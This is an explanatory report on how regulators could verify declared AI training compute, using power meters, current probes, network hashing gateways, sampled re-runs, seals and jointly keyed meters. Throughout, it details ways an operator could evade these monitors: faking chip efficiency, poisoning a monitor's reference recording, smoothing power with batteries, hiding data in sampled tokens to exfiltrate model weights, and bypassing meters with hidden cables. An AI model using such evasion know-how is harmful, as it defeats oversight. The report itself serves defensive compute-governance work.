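10,000 × 1 kW × 2,160 hours = 21,600 megawatt-hours

The fleet performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so each one cost 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

In compute accounting, the regulator calculates how much energy the declared work should have needed and compares this with the meter reading. If the company declares only 2 × 10^25 operations, those should have needed about 13,900 megawatt-hours, which leaves 7,700 of the metered megawatt-hours unexplained. The company might answer that its software was inefficient and each operation really used 3.9 picojoules. The regulator can reject this only if it knows the chips' efficiency well.

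| Uncertainty in energy per operation | Operations that fit the meter reading | Room for hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| ±3% | 3.02 to 3.21 × 10^25 | 0.19 × 10^25 |
| ±10% | 2.83 to 3.46 × 10^25 | 0.63 × 10^25 |
| ±20% | 2.59 to 3.89 × 10^25 | 1.30 × 10^25 |
| ±50% | 2.07 to 6.22 × 10^25 | 4.15 × 10^25 |

To rule out a hidden run at the EU's threshold of 10^25, the regulator would have to know the energy per operation to within about 16%.

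Estimating how much computation a data center performs from its power draw is difficult, because the company chooses most of what determines the energy used per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. An operation used from 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of power. 16-bit operations used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied.

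A company that wants to hide work needs both spare energy and spare time. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Measured against the same capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than either of these limits:

energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time: (1 − h) × 2

In the energy limit, the company runs its declared work at the lowest energy per operation, while the regulator has to allow for the highest. The company uses the difference for hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds the 0.26. The time limit has a factor of 2 because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At h = 0.42 both limits equal 1.16, so the company could hide more operations than the chip could have done at 16 bits in the whole period.

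This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also ran an actual attack. They compared an honest run on numbers that take more energy to process with a dishonest run on numbers that take less. The dishonest run also did hidden work, which brought its total energy up to that of the honest run. The hidden work used 41% of the chip's capacity.

The limit falls as the regulator learns or can assume more. The last column applies the A100's figures to the example fleet, which could do 7.8 × 10^25 operations at full speed. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers did not extend their limit to a whole data center.

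| What the regulator knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Hidden operations cost as much as those in a real language model | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| The chips were warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

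Even the last row allows nearly half the EU's threshold. The second row also requires knowing the clock speed at which the company ran its chips, because speed affects voltage and voltage affects energy. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. An antenna beside the rack might detect it, but nobody can yet do this reliably enough for an inspection.

Baker and colleagues also suggest counting chip-hours and assuming that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. The example fleet had 21.6 million chip-hours. If the best achievable utilization is 45%, an honest declaration of 3.1 × 10^25 operations accounts for 19.2 million of them, and the remaining chip-hours could have been used for 3.9 × 10^24 undeclared operations. If that limit is 60%, the undeclared operations could reach 1.6 × 10^25, and an honest company that ran its chips at 40% would look suspicious.

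### Calibrating a chip with unpublished specifications

When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. A regulator could therefore calibrate its figures on one Nvidia GPU and apply them to others of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure how accurate the figures would be for a different chip model.

If a company designs an accelerator and keeps every unit, the regulator cannot buy one to test, and no other users have published results showing what utilization the chip can achieve. The regulator would have to rely on the company's figures or measure the chips in the company's building.

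An inspector who times a known calculation on randomly chosen chips to check their peak speed could also record their power use with an independent meter. These benchmark runs should cover each number format, several clock speeds and different kinds of data.

The company has an incentive to make its chips look inefficient in these tests. If they use 3 picojoules per operation in the benchmark but 2.5 in normal work, the company can attribute all 21,600 megawatt-hours to 2.6 × 10^25 operations and hide another 0.5 × 10^25. The inspector should therefore test chips at short notice, with the settings they were already using, and treat the lowest energy per operation ever measured as the true figure. If outsiders can rent the same chip, as they can with TPUs, their measurements provide another check.

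### Recognizing training from its power use

Power measurements can also help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

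They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected each of the first three at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small add-on for the model, and the software detected it only 48–88% of the time. That rate rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update.

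The probe took 10 million readings a second. At two bytes each, 10,000 such probes would produce 200 gigabytes a second. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold barely lowered accuracy and would bring the total below one gigabyte a second.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current while it did its declared work and had software flag anything that looked different, so the method needed no examples of forbidden work. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model on one GPU. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data center raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour.

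A company could defeat this method by training during the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of recording used to set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. He warns that a lack of alarms is no evidence that the monitor works. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

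A single meter for the whole building might be enough to detect a large training run. The run's chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With two or more readings a second, the simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At two readings a second and two bytes per reading, 90 days of data would take up only about 31 megabytes.

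The simulated operator hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings by varying the amount of work in each step. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way also took 93–267% more computation to produce an equally good model. But the researchers did not simulate batteries large enough to smooth out the power draw, and such batteries could remove its rhythm altogether.

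Ansari rated power monitoring as deployable for coarse detection, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had published its false-alarm rates. These autumn studies give some early figures, though none tested an accelerator that a developer designed for itself. The methods also identify training without measuring how much took place. They would be most useful at sites where a company had declared only inference, or during an agreed pause in training.

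### Taps on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that hashes all the data entering or leaving a cluster. The regulator receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the company has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work accounts for that data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

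A fully used 100-gigabit link carries about 97 petabytes in 90 days, and the company would have to store all of it. If the gateway produced one 32-byte hash per megabyte, the regulator would receive about 3 terabytes of hashes.

To stop the company from hiding messages in the traffic, the gateway sends packets on a fixed schedule and fills their optional fields with random numbers that both sides generate together. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A model samples its words partly at random, and re-running it does not always reproduce them exactly, so a company could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 10,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 2 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 46 days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

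The gateway does not reveal work whose results stay inside the data center, so a company could secretly train a model and use it in the same building. Taps between the chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require changes to the advanced hardware connecting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of identifying work from the traffic within a server as medium, but training and inference both divide work among chips, so their traffic patterns might not differ enough to tell them apart.

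Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Meters and taps do not prove that the declared work took place. An inspector could check this if the company saved a model's state at regular intervals during training. The inspector would pick a few intervals at random, re-run the training from one saved state to the next on a trusted cluster, and compare the results. Re-running 1% of the example fleet's work would take 100 similar chips 90 days.

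The trusted cluster would hold the company's most valuable secrets. To protect both sides, Baker and colleagues propose that the regulator supply and operate the cluster while the company controls everything that leaves the room.

A company could still pad its declaration by claiming the same work twice, or by submitting code full of useless calculations that it never ran, and use the freed chips for something else. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but useless calculations are harder to find, and reliable tests for faked training records are still a research problem.

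In-house chips cause another difficulty because results can differ slightly between chip designs. If the regulator uses the company's chips, it risks relying on hardware with a back door. If it uses other chips, the company has to translate its code, and the results may match only approximately. Baker and colleagues suggest using both and comparing the results. Imitating the company's chip in software would avoid the problem, but one expert told them this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip.

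### Counting, sealing and watching

Simpler physical checks would protect the instruments and make sure that they cover the whole fleet.

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses | Data or accuracy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling flow and temperature | Heat from a power supply that bypasses the meter | The kind of work, and quick changes | One reading a minute is enough | Ordinary industrial sensors |
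| Cameras | People moving chips or touching instruments | What the chips compute | About 2 terabytes per camera in 90 days, at 2 megabits a second | Already standard in data centers, but the company controls them |
| Seals | Whether someone has opened a rack or meter | Changes to software | One check per seal at each visit | Long used in nuclear inspections |
| Chip inventory | Missing or swapped chips | Chips at undeclared sites | Exact if inspectors check every chip, otherwise depends on the sample | Possible now, but better with serial numbers that are hard to copy |
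| Inspection | Hidden rooms, extra cables and altered instruments | What happens between visits | Depends on access and notice | Possible now, where the law allows it |

Cooling is a good check on the power meter because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. If water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the building, removing 10 megawatts of heat takes about 240 liters a second. If the meter reads 10 megawatts but an inspector measures 290 liters a second, the water is removing about 2 megawatts more heat than the metered electricity could produce.

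An inventory needs seals or simultaneous visits. Otherwise, a company that had secretly moved 1,000 chips from Iowa could borrow 1,000 from another declared site for the inspection.

The personnel layers need almost no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, so that employers cannot easily block a complaint, and ask only narrow questions that protect trade secrets. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but a violation might involve only a few loyal employees, and fewer people will need to know as AI takes over more of the research. Even so, staff could reveal violations that sensors miss, such as a cable that an electrician ran around a meter.

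### FlexHEG, between the chip and the building

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the design mentioned earlier, seals a second processor in with the accelerator. This guarantee processor can read the accelerator's data directly, so it does not have to infer the workload from power use. Petrie and Aarne favor putting it in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster and which someone other than the accelerator's designer might be able to build.

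Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older accelerators in frontier development. Adding the processor to existing accelerators would be faster. In April 2025 they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but a year later Ansari still classed the design as needing research. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power from outside.

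As a rough guide, they suggest that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that would be $3–6 million, $15 million and $60 million.

An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough if regulators only want to verify claims, but if they also want to enforce rules, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get around those rules.

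The guarantee processor signs its reports with a private key, so all the questions about accelerator keys apply to it too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to set the rules. If an AI developer made the guarantee processors for its own fleet and signed their firmware, regulators would again have to trust the developer. The approach helps most if an independent company makes the processor to an open design.

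### Whose keys are in the power meter

A power meter also has to sign its readings, or the company could change them on the way to the regulator. As with an accelerator's device secret, neither the company nor the regulator should have a copy of the meter's key.

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, using cameras and other instruments in plants that the host country runs. Neither side will accept an instrument that only the other has examined, because the inspector has to trust that the host has not altered it and the host has to trust that it is not a spying device.

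A power meter could be put under joint custody in much the same way. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs, shared oversight of manufacture, and dismantling a random sample. Combined with joint control of the key, this might work as follows:

1. A factory that both sides accept makes 100 identical meters.
2. The two sides draw one at random to install and take ten others apart.
3. The installed meter generates its own key pair while both sides watch, and each side records the public key.
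4. Each side puts its own seal on the meter, so neither can open it unnoticed.
5. The company receives a copy of everything the meter sends, so it can check that nothing else leaves the building.

A cheater would have to rig 50 of the 100 meters to have an even chance of getting a rigged one installed. The examiners who dismantle ten meters would then have a more than 99.9% chance of finding a rigged one, provided they could recognize it.

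A company could hardly allow this for its accelerators, which are expensive, complicated and full of trade secrets, but a meter is none of these. Each side could even put its own meter on the same cable and compare the readings. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that works similarly, with passive optical splitters that give each side a copy of the signal to run through its own processors, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

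A genuine key does not prove that the meter is on the right cable. If a second cable supplies 2 megawatts directly to the racks, the meter's signed readings will be accurate but will omit that power. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants on site during construction, looking for hidden rooms and piping. Inspectors could check a data center the same way for hidden rooms and undeclared cables, and should start before the walls are closed.

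Ansari argues that governance hardware should follow the IAEA's example and aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it completely. An alarm would lead to questions, because a company might have an innocent reason to depart from its declared work. The comparison is limited, though, because a seal can stay on a container of nuclear material for years, while a data center's software may change every day and each new kind of work needs a new reference recording.

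### Undeclared sites, leaks and cost

The most serious objection to relying on sensors is that they cover only the buildings where someone has installed them, and better sensors would not change that. The hidden 1,000-chip site in the earlier example would reach the EU's threshold in under ten months while drawing only about 1 megawatt, which is not unusual for a factory. Satellite images, equipment suppliers' records and the tracking of chips from the foundry could help inspectors find it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

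Sensors can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals like the ones inspectors would measure. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building should reveal far less than a probe that takes millions a second from each chip, but it is easier to fool. A reasonable compromise would be to analyze detailed recordings in a room that both sides guard and release only the result.

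One meter per building would be cheap. Narrowing the margin of error might require a sensor for every chip, and staff to maintain the sensors and investigate alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. Companies would have good reason to resist such monitoring for ordinary work, so a regulator could start with building-level meters and install probes only where the figures were inconsistent.

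### What the chips can add

A chip has direct access to the code and data it runs, so it could in principle report how many operations went into a particular model. From outside the chip, training one large model can look much like training several smaller ones. On-chip features could therefore give the most precise reports, if regulators had reason to believe them. They can also help with undeclared sites, because a chip that needs a license to run will stop even in a building that no inspector knows about.

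A regulator could use sensors to check the chips' reports. If the chips in the example fleet left out a training run of 10^25 operations, they would report 2.1 × 10^25. The meter would show 21,600 megawatt-hours, so each reported operation would appear to have used 3.7 picojoules, compared with 2.5 in the benchmark. To make the figures agree, the company would also have to falsify the benchmark, find another source of electricity or declare work that it never did.
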